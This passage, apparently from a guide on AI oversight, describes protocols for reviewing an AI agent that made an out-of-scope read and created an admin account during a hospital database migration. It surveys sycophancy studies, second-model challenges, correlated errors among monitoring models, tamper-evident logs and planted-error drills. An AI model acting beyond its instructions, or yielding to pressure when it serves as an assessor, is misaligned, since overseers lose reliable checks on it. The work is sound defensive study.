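Of the models that had held out for three turns, 44% gave way when the user claimed to have sources, a larger share than gave way to the opinions of friends or to the final demand. The claim of sources may not be the only cause, because the same turn also accuses the model of being unhelpful and always follows two turns of pressure. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the pressure turns for six models, the overall rate of agreement fell in five of them but stayed above 44% in all except GPT-5.4-Mini. The scoring was also strict, counting a reply as agreement if it called the belief reasonable, even when it included a warning.

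Joy and Farhan gave the judge examples of safe answers, including one that offers to look at the user's articles but keeps to the medical advice in the meantime. Similarly, when an overseer cites evidence that an AI assessor hasn't seen, the assessor should offer to look at it and keep its position until then. Telling the assessor to resist pressure is a poor substitute. An instruction to ignore the user's further comments and corrections reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies, but at the hospital it would also make the assessor ignore the out-of-scope read.

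Most of these models were small or are no longer current. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a smaller test in which the strongest form of pressure was a false claim attributed to a clinician mentioned in the patient's record. Larger models resisted much better, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally gave in.

### Measuring how much an opinion moves a model

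An opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts towards the user's opinion isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* separates sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking the model for a probability under three conditions. The prompt gives the evidence alone, adds that a named stranger believes a particular outcome, or adds that the user believes it. If the model shifts further for the user than for the stranger, the excess is an imperfect sign of sycophancy, because the model might reasonably assume that the user knows more than a stranger.

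The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a given culture. Like many oversight cases, these questions are uncertain or disputed. The method uses two measures and doesn't need an answer key.

The first is the change in the logarithm of the model's odds. If the logarithms are natural, exponentiating this change gives the likelihood ratio that the model in effect assigned to the opinion. For GPT-4o mini, the ratio was about 1.5 for the user's opinion and 1.4 for a stranger's. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, it was about 3.2 for the user's opinion, while a stranger's opinion had no effect. A model that started at 0.60 would move to 0.69 with a ratio of 1.5 and to 0.83 with a ratio of 3.2, without having been given any new facts. Training the Llama model to prefer whichever of its answers was closer to Bayes' rule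 reduced its ratio for the user's opinion from 3.2 to about 2.0.

The second measure compares the model's answer with what its own estimates imply. The model estimates how probable the claim was before the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should reach. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' root-mean-square error ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 when they stated their probabilities directly. Adding the user's opinion raised the overall error in some cases and lowered it in others, by at most 0.06.

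*BASIL* explains the mixed result by separating two cases. When a model had already moved too far and the opinion pushed it further, its error grew by definition. When it had moved too little, the opinion usually brought it closer to the right answer, but for the wrong reason. At the hospital, an AI assessor that learned of the out-of-scope read might lower its figure only from 0.95 to 0.92, then to 0.86 when the overseer sounded annoyed. The evidence rule would accept the final figure because the read supports it.

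Errors of 0.20 or more are large for a decision that depends on the difference between 0.86 and 0.90. The tested models were mostly small, so a current assessor may do better, but the software should still do the multiplication. The software can ask the assessor, in a fresh context, how often agents acting within their instructions make such a read and how often agents acting outside them do, then calculate the new odds from the two answers.

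### When having to justify a change helps

The rule also assumes that people judge better when they have to give reasons. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock and Mellers list benefits such as better-calibrated probabilities and more attention to evidence against one's own hypothesis. They also list harms, such as investing more in a failing course of action, being distracted by weak evidence and accepting arguments that only sound plausible.

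In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that improve it require people to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without pressure to defend what they said or did before. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, summarising the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this work, adds that people must know about the audience before they form an opinion and must believe it is well informed and cares about accuracy.

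An organisation can arrange most of this. If the hospital's head of IT reviews the overseer's changes of position, she knows he wants the migration finished and can give the reasons he would like to read. It is harder for her to tailor her reasons to a reviewer chosen at random from qualified colleagues after the decision. Before she opens the case, the organisation should tell her that there will be a review.

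The condition about past statements is harder to meet, because the protocol has just had the overseer lock in a first assessment. If only changes need a reason, keeping the first answer takes less effort than revising it. Both parties should therefore respond to every new item, including those that don't change their assessment. An overseer who stays at 0.60 after opening the ticket has to explain why the ticket's likelihood ratio is 1, perhaps because the agent filed it.

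Giving reasons can also become a formality. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that people held accountable only for their procedure will focus on looking rigorous, while people held accountable only for results may be punished for bad luck or learn to manipulate the score. The evidence rule is mostly about procedure. A reviewer who checks only that the boxes are filled in will encourage people to do no more than fill them in, so some reviews should include opening the ticket again.

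### Objections to the rule

An opinion from an honest, informed person is evidence, and the agreement theorems show that under ideal conditions an exact probability can convey everything the person stating it knows. The rule discards that information when the person cannot explain the basis for it. For example, a database engineer may sense that something is wrong with a migration long before she can cite a log line.

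Her track record partly solves this problem because other people can check it. If her past first assessments favoured continuing in 80% of the cases where the agent turned out to be within its instructions and 20% of those where it was not, a new first assessment in favour has a likelihood ratio of 4. This works only for assessments she made before hearing anyone else's, and only for what they add to the evidence already counted. An AI assessor's reaction to the overseer's opinion needs the same caution, since models can give opposing advice far too much weight. Where no track record exists, the rule does lose information, and an organisation that uses it has to accept that loss.

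People and models can also settle on an answer and find the reasons later. Khurana and colleagues cite a finding that up to 57% of citations in systems that retrieve documents were added after the model had produced its answer. The rule cannot detect this, but for a single decision that often doesn't matter. A ticket with a ratio of 4 supports a move to 0.86 even if the overseer changed position because of fatigue and found the ticket afterwards.

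The remaining part of the objection concerns selective searching. Suppose the AI assessor looks in ten independent places, each with a 40% chance of containing a reassuring document if the agent is within its instructions and a 10% chance if it is not. The assessor reports one document and doesn't mention the other nine searches. One document from one search would have a likelihood ratio of 4. But the chance of finding at least one in ten searches is 99% if the agent is within its instructions and 65% if it is not, a ratio of only about 1.5. A party that cites a document should therefore also report where else it looked and what it found there.

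A fluent party can overwhelm the other with citations. Ten individually weak items, each with a ratio of 1.2, multiply to 6.2 if they are independent, which would take the overseer from 0.60 to just over 0.90 and let the agent continue. If all ten merely restate the ticket, they add no evidence, but she would have to open ten documents to find out. Since unopened items don't count, flooding her with citations cannot win the argument outright, but it can use up the time she needs to check the access log.

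A cap on items per round helps. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a similar limit for public deliberation of three challenges per participant per round, with more for people whose views are under-represented. The proposal has no trial results. For an oversight decision, each party could submit its three strongest items and hold the rest for a later round. A cap is unfair to a sound case that consists of ten weak, independent signs, so a party should be able to ask for more time and have a colleague check the signs together.

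The last objection is that the rule protects a wrong first view. Making both parties respond to each new item and letting them cite their own errors reduce this problem, but the rule still holds an overseer to her first view if she has become uneasy and cannot say why. If she started at 0.95 and now feels closer to 0.80, the rule counts her at 0.95 and the agent continues, and wrongly continuing does more harm than wrongly stopping. She can still look for evidence that the rule would accept, for instance by having someone disable the new administrator account on a test copy of the database and see whether the migration runs without it.

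## Adding a second model that argues the other side

The evidence rule limits how far a party can move on the evidence it has, but it can't supply evidence that neither party looked for. Once the overseer and the AI assessor agree, neither has much reason to keep looking. The protocol therefore adds a second model to argue against the winning position. An organisation has to decide when this model enters, which side it argues, what information it gets, whose model it is and what it must produce.

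### A question about the ticket's date

After their exchange, the hospital's overseer and the AI assessor both put the probability at 0.86, so they favor stopping the agent. The software gives the second model the evidence file and instructs it to argue for continuing. Its response is a question about whether someone filed the change ticket before the agent created the account. The ticket shows only a date, and the account appeared on the same day.

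Neither party had thought to ask when the ticket was filed. A ticket from before the account existed suggests that the IT department knew the account would be created, while a later ticket may be an attempt to cover for it. The ticket's likelihood ratio of 4 doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it assumes that 40% of agents acting within their instructions and 10% of agents acting outside them have a ticket, whatever its date. Suppose those figures split by date as follows.

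| When someone filed the ticket | Agents within instructions | Agents outside instructions | Ratio | Overseer's odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the account existed | 36% | 4% | 9 | 13.5 to 1 | 0.93 | Continue |
| After the account existed | 4% | 6% | 0.67 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Stop |
| Unknown | 40% | 10% | 4 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | Stop |

Stopping the agent without asking about the time has an expected loss of 0.86. If the overseer finds out the time first and acts on the answer, that falls to 0.60. Until the IT department looks up the time, both parties stay at 0.86 and the agent stays stopped. The question would have been just as useful if the overseer had given in to the assessor's 0.95, in which case the second model would have argued for stopping.

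The question was useful, but the fact that the model objected was not evidence that the agent was within its instructions. A model told to argue for continuing will do so either way, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Organisations assigned people to disagree long before they could assign a model to do it. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the plan that the group prefers. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Researchers in strategic management disagreed about which works better, and Schwenk (1989) pooled their studies to settle the dispute in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. For an overseer, it is more useful to compare these techniques with having no dissent at all. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s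 advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups using either technique did better than groups that relied on expert advice without any built-in conflict. An overseer who accepts her assessor's verdict without challenge is in much the same position as a group relying on expert advice alone.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if a dissenter believes his own argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured paying low compensation in a case and saw arguments that supposedly came from three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant. In some conditions the third argued for high compensation, either as his real opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same either way, so any difference in the participant's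 thinking had to come from what she believed about him.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their existing view. They then compared the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and found that sincere dissenters did better than devil's advocates. This held whether people knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending, and that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

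These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether decisions were correct, and the dissenters were all supposedly human. It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model. But an overseer can get something close to it by having the second model give its own verdict on the evidence file before the software tells it which side to argue. If the model disagrees with the winning position at that stage, it does so without being told to, and its disagreement is evidence to the extent that its track record is good. If it agrees, the software has it argue the other side anyway and labels the argument as assigned, and the overseer should then count only the evidence that the argument cites.

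A model may be better than a colleague at playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which human devil's advocates struggled to argue points they did not believe and raised superficial objections. It also summarises a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups made risk predictions with a language model as devil's advocate. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under certain conditions.

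Other groups saw less benefit. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the AI devil's advocate made disagreeing less lonely. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it was better to save the energy. Overseers with a dozen cases waiting will probably reach the same conclusion if the second model rarely finds anything.

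### Hearing one model or two

An overseer who talks only to her assessor hears one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether people judge better when they hear both. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable.

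Each participant chose which of two statements seemed true and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, over three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy defending one statement, true or false. Both groups then chose again. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, but each comparison included far fewer.

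| What participants did | Number | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one model | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 12.4% | 20.2% |

Only the improvement in the second row is statistically significant. People who questioned a single model changed their minds more often than people who read a debate, but they were about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

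The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate can do. Two other groups read debates the same way before a discussion and gained 11 and 4 points, either of which could be due to chance. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48% right to 59%, a smaller but more reliable gain. The evidence that debate is better than a single adviser is weaker. The people in the second row started 10 points below those in the first, so they had more room to improve. Even with the three debate groups combined, chance could explain the gap between their final accuracy and the single adviser's 49%.

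Carro and colleagues also got a large gain from voting. After the experiments, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three that never met, and counted their votes weighted by confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% to 62.5% for a simple majority vote. When real groups talked after the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), while their confidence rose. A hospital with three overseers available for a difficult case would do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them talk until they agree.

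The test differs from oversight in several ways. The participants were volunteers told not to look anything up, whereas an overseer can open the ticket. The questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist in the ten technologies checked them.

### Letting models judge the argument

The debate study gives little support for saving the overseer's time by having another model read the arguments and pick the winner. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

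The larger models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers ran further tests in which a prompt gave each judge a true or a false belief about the technology. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1%. It barely improved the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and tended to strengthen whichever belief the prompt had given them. The prompt also told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

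Panels of three or seven model judges also read a debate and then discussed it for three rounds. Uniform panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew on five models. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched to the majority's view during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority judge had the right answer | Minority judge had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
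| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, while the reverse was true in mixed panels. The reversal is statistically clear only for panels of seven. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, such as a religion and a political party, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. Making a uniform panel of three reach a consensus was worse still, lowering its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. An overseer who asks several copies of her assessor to discuss a case and return one answer risks this kind of pressure-driven agreement. She can avoid it by running the assessor five times separately and comparing the answers herself.

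### How often two models miss the same thing

A second model can catch the assessor's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose each model misses 20% of faults, so the assessor misses 200 out of 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the second model misses 20% of those 200, which leaves 40 faults, or 4% of the total, that neither model catches. But the faults that one model misses are often hard for the other to catch too. If the second model misses 60% of the 200, 120 faults get through, or 12% of the total.

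Recent measurements are closer to the second figure. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, missed 94 of the errors when it reviewed its work in a new session. GPT-5.4 missed 65 of those 94, or 69%. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, GPT-5.4 would have missed about 54 of the 94.

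GPT-5.4 still added more than a second Claude review did, finding 29 errors that the first Claude review had missed, compared with 8. But that second Claude review happened to be weak, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one by each model, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from its being a different model. Song also warns that nobody can check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and that no person audited the program that matched findings to planted errors.

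The strongest current models share errors to a similar degree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. At that correlation, if two models are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

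The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use another developer's model. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked labels for online shopping, the correlations were 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they shared a developer, but also if they were more accurate. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from different developers can also make almost identical errors. One pair, from Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87%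 of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A weaker second model can be more independent of the first, but it may also be much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and small ones with public weights, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The table applies these averages to 1,000 comparisons, 80 of which the first model gets wrong.

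| Second model | Objects to the 80 wrong verdicts | Objects to the 920 right verdicts | Objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| A small model | 44 | 304 | 13% |

The small model catches 12 more mistakes, but the overseer must handle almost 350 objections to find them. Similarly, in Song's experiment, a small reviewer from another developer did no better overall than Claude did reviewing its own work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on computer-chip designs, found that AI reviewers seldom missed bugs but routinely rejected correct work, and it recommends measuring those false rejections. A strong second model from another developer is therefore a sensible first choice, if it does well on the organisation's own past cases. One suitable measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026),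 is how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the times at least one of them is wrong.

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By Kohli's calculation, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Even so, an overseer should not skip her checks just because three models agree.

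### When a challenge does harm

A challenge can correct a mistaken overseer, but it can also lead one who was right to switch to a wrong answer. Across the three groups that read a debate and answered the same question again, 58 of the 167 people who started out wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, and 25 of the 157 who started out right (16%) switched to the wrong one. At those rates, debate improves a group's accuracy only if fewer than about 69% of its members were right at the start. A group that started at 90% would fall to 79%. Experienced overseers may be harder to sway than online volunteers, but an organisation whose overseers are usually right has more to lose from challenging every decision than the headline result suggests.

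*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found the same trade-off in three randomised experiments on AI advice. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they accepted the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often. This happened whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, asking sometimes reduced overreliance on the AI without making them reject its correct advice more often.

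That is an argument for bringing in the second model only on request. But Kokje and colleagues' participants had to press a key to see an AI's verdict, and they did so for only about a quarter of the pairs. An overseer who is tired and already agrees with her assessor has little reason to ask for an argument. A reasonable compromise is to bring in the second model automatically when agreement comes quickly, for instance when the two first assessments match or the parties agree after one round, as they did at the hospital. In other cases the overseer can ask for it. The software should also add it to a small random sample of the remaining cases, so the organisation can count how often it finds a real problem and how often it leads someone to abandon a correct decision.

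The second model should argue against whichever position is winning, even though wrongly continuing does nine times as much harm as wrongly stopping. If it always argued for stopping, overseers would soon learn to expect its objections and discount them, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether a stopped migration was legitimate.

### What the second model sees and what it must produce

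The second model should see the evidence file but not the conversation, which contains every insistent or emotional message that got past the rules. Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers who could see previous reviewers' conclusions only confirmed them. The pilot has not been peer reviewed, but its result is consistent with how models behave under social pressure. The software should record the second model's own verdict first, and then needs to tell it only which side to argue.

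A model that hasn't read the conversation may raise points the parties have already settled. The AI devil's advocate in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) has a separate component that compares new messages with old ones by meaning to catch repetition, and the same check would work here.

The second model's instructions can follow those in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), whose devil's advocate must state the current consensus, argue for a rival in no more than 75 words, keep to factual differences and invent nothing. For an oversight decision, every objection must also cite an item in the evidence file or ask a question that somebody can answer from a source. This rule excludes "The agent may be hiding something" but allows the question about the ticket's date. *RTLReviewBench* reports that asking reviewers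 for their reasoning before their verdict improved their work more than any other change tested.

Even specific objections can be wrong, because the second model has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used a keyword search to sort 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, and classed 187 of them as the reviewer's misconceptions. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. At the hospital, a second model might object that the billing database doesn't have a certain type of administrator account, when that type is just newer than the model's training data. A database administrator could dismiss that objection in a minute, but only if the model named the account type.

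The second model is especially likely to search selectively because its job is to find support for one side, so it too must report where it looked and found nothing.

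## Logging changes of position and reading the log

Once the second model has asked about the ticket, the hospital's case contains several positions, three items of evidence and one open question. In a month, the overseer will probably not remember why she moved from 0.60 to 0.86, so the software logs every position with the reason for it. Somebody can use the log to check that decision, and reading a few hundred logs can reveal habits that no single decision would.

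### What each entry contains

Every position gets its own entry, including a decision to stay put after new evidence. The entry gives:

- a sequence number and the time
- the round
- who took the position and, for a model, its exact version and instructions
- the verdict and probability
- the item of evidence cited for any change, with its likelihood ratio
- who opened the source and what they found there.

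The model version matters because a developer's update can change how easily a model gives way to pressure. If a reviewer pooled decisions from before and after the update, the results would describe neither version.

As with the first assessments, people and models can add entries but cannot alter them. To make tampering visible, the software can store in each entry a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's text. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the organisation should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. At the hospital, the agent under review has just created an administrator account, so the organisation should also keep the log on a system the agent cannot reach.

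The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the discussion. She reads the first assessments and the evidence, writes down how far she thinks each party should have moved, and only then looks at how far they actually moved. If she saw the outcome first, she might reason backwards from it, as the FBI's examiners did with Mayfield's fingerprint.

The hospital's log might look like this. E1 is the account's details, E2 the out-of-scope read and E3 the change ticket.

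| No. | Time | Round | Author | Position | Cited | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05 | First assessment | Overseer | Stop, 0.60 | E1, E2 | None yet |
| 2 | 10:09 | First assessment | AI assessor, version 3.1 | Continue, 0.95 | E1, E3 | None yet |
| 3 | 10:16 | 1 | Overseer | Stop, 0.86 | E3, ratio 4 | Overseer opened the ticket |
| 4 | 10:16 | 1 | AI assessor, version 3.1 | Stop, 0.86 | E2, ratio 0.3 | Assessor read the log lines |
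| 5 | 10:22 | Challenge | Second model, version 2.0 | Stop, 0.86 (own verdict) | E1, E2, E3 | Second model read all three |
| 6 | 10:23 | Challenge | Second model, version 2.0 | Assigned to argue for continuing | Asks whether E3 is older than the account | Open, with the IT department |
| 7 | 10:25 | Challenge | Overseer | Stop, 0.86 | Nothing new | Waiting for the answer to entry 6 |

If entry 3 read "Continue, 0.95" and still cited only the ticket, a reviewer could quickly see that the ticket doesn't support so large a change.

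### A specification from accounting

The fullest published specification for such a record comes from accounting. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, a preprint dated November 2026, propose an Adaptive Collaboration Protocol for accountants who use a language model on matters of judgment, such as whether a company can stay in business. It has four stages:

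1. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level before seeing anything from the model.
2. The software shows the model's conclusion, with a source for each claim and a list of what is missing or uncertain.
3. The accountant answers three questions: how far she agrees, what evidence one party consulted and the other did not, and where her reasoning differs.
4. She signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the model's, and the record keeps everything from the earlier stages.

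A small program checks the order of events and rejects any sequence that the protocol does not permit. The full version of the protocol permits the following order.

| What has just happened | What may happen next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The accountant's own estimate |
| The accountant's own estimate | The model's advice |
| The model's advice | The answers to the three questions |
| The answers to the three questions | A challenge to the model, or the final conclusion |
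| A challenge to the model | The model's reply to that challenge |
| The model's reply | Another challenge, or the final conclusion |
| The final conclusion | Nothing |

The program assumes that no two events have the same time, but Huang and colleagues warn that real events can. Entries 3 and 4 in the hospital log share a time, so the log needs sequence numbers.

A separate program checks the record's contents. They would translate to the hospital roughly like this.

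| Part of the record | What it holds | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The rules and date that apply to the judgment | The agent's instructions and the migration they cover |
| Evidence | An identifier, version, location and hash for each source | The access log and the ticket |
| Claims | Each claim, its sources and whether somebody has marked it as supported | "The ticket covers the new account" |
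| First estimate | The value, evidence, reasons and confidence | Entry 1 |
| Verification | Agreement, added evidence, differences and a list of exceptions | The overseer's check of the ticket |
| Exchanges | The text of each challenge and reply | Round 1 |
| Final record | The conclusion, its reasons, the outcome of each exception and a signature | The overseer's final position |

The list of exceptions is worth copying. It includes every contested or unsupported claim, and the accountant cannot close the record until she has marked each one as addressed, accepted with a reason, or grounds for withholding the decision. The question about when somebody filed the ticket would go on that list, so the overseer could not close the case without dealing with it.

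Huang and colleagues tested the order checker on 26 invented sequences of events and the record checker on 33 invented records, and both gave the intended results. But neither program can determine whether an entry is true. In a related exercise, they searched three banks' annual reports for the source of particular figures. One search was for Barclays' £36 million allowance for losses on a group of mortgages known as Stage 1. The top result was a page from the right report with the right year, unit and amount, but the £36 million on that page was the total of a different table, whose Stage 1 figure was £7 million. They then built a record with this kind of mismatch between a claim's wording and its structured fields, and a stricter version of the checker accepted it. A correct ticket number can likewise lead to an approval for a different account, so the hospital's log should give the line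 of the ticket that names the account.

The protocol leaves some work to whoever adopts it. Huang and colleagues did not build storage that prevents changes to old entries. Their record keeps the exchanges with the model as text but doesn't list the model's position after each one, so a reviewer would have to work out when the model gave way. They also count a model's numerical confidence as calibrated only after someone has tested it on separate cases. The assessor's confidence of 0.95 in the hospital's log deserves the same caution.

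Huang and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the protocol improves accountants' judgment. They outline a trial in which every participant would first give an unaided estimate on three cases. The trial would then randomly assign participants to one of four conditions: no AI, fixed advice from a model, the same advice with the three questions, or the advice and questions with the option of challenging the model. The main comparisons would measure the effect of adding the questions to the advice, and then of adding the option to challenge. The trial could not show whether recording an estimate first helps, because everybody would do it. Their worked example has 225 people in each condition, but they have not recruited anyone or settled how to score the answers.

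### Planting wrong advice

A log can show that an overseer switched to the assessor's view, but not whether the assessor was right. To learn that, the organisation needs some cases with known answers, including some in which the assessor's advice is deliberately wrong.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, describe how to plant mistakes in an AI's advice. They compare the method to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An investigator edits the advice by hand, or instructs the AI to make a convincing mistake, and checks whether the user catches it. The procedure's five steps could work as follows at the hospital.

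1. **Choose the mistake.** It should be one that a competent overseer could catch. The assessor might cite a genuine ticket that approves a different account.
2. **Assess the risk.** The drill should use a copy of a closed case, so that approving it starts nothing. Hunter and colleagues would never run drills in live settings such as nuclear command, and they suggest letting doctors suspend them in an emergency.
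3. **Run the drill** without telling the overseer which case it is.
4. **Look for harm.** The investigator tells the overseer afterwards what happened, undoes any effects and checks whether the drills are making staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice.
5. **Correct the problem.** The mildest response is a warning, followed by training if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation should change the procedure or stop using the AI for the task.

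Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following an AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Overreliance is usually hard to establish, but the locked first assessment helps here. If an overseer recorded the right verdict and then abandoned it for planted advice, she had a better answer of her own.

Hunter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to draft emails to patients, with a planted mistake in one draft in every thousand. At that rate, an overseer who handles a dozen cases a day would need more than 800 working days to see ten planted mistakes. An oversight team will have to plant mistakes more often or set aside time for practice on closed cases. The method is also only a proposal. Hunter and colleagues suggest testing it on about 150 medical students but report no results.

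### Measuring whether overseers can tell good advice from bad

Suppose the hospital collects 40 cases with known answers in which the overseer's first verdict differed from the assessor's. The assessor was right in 30 of them and wrong by design in the other 10. The overseer switched to the assessor's verdict in 24 of the 30 and in 6 of the 10.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the advice matches an overseer's first assessment, nobody can tell whether the overseer relied on the advice. The hospital can therefore measure reliance only from cases where the two disagree, and it couldn't identify those cases without a first assessment.

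The hit rate is the share of right advice that she accepted, 24/30 or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she accepted, 6/10 or 0.60. In signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty, these rates are used to calculate sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she tells right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, measures how readily she accepts advice of either kind.

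> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.80) is 0.84. Since z(0.60) is 0.25, the overseer's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. A d′ of 0 would mean she accepted wrong advice as often as right advice. Her c is about −0.55, and a negative c means a bias towards accepting advice.

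Neither accuracy nor the rate of agreement would reveal this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that such measures can hide a change in how much evidence people demand. The table compares the overseer with two imaginary colleagues who had the same 40 disagreements.

| Overseer | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Right at the end | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
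| The hospital's overseer | 24 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 28 of 40 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| A more discerning colleague | 20 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 28 of 40 | 1.27 | +0.21 |
| A colleague who always gives way | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 | 0 | Extreme |

The colleague who always gives way to the assessor has the best accuracy, because the assessor was right in three-quarters of these cases. But she would also approve anything a faulty or hostile assessor recommended.

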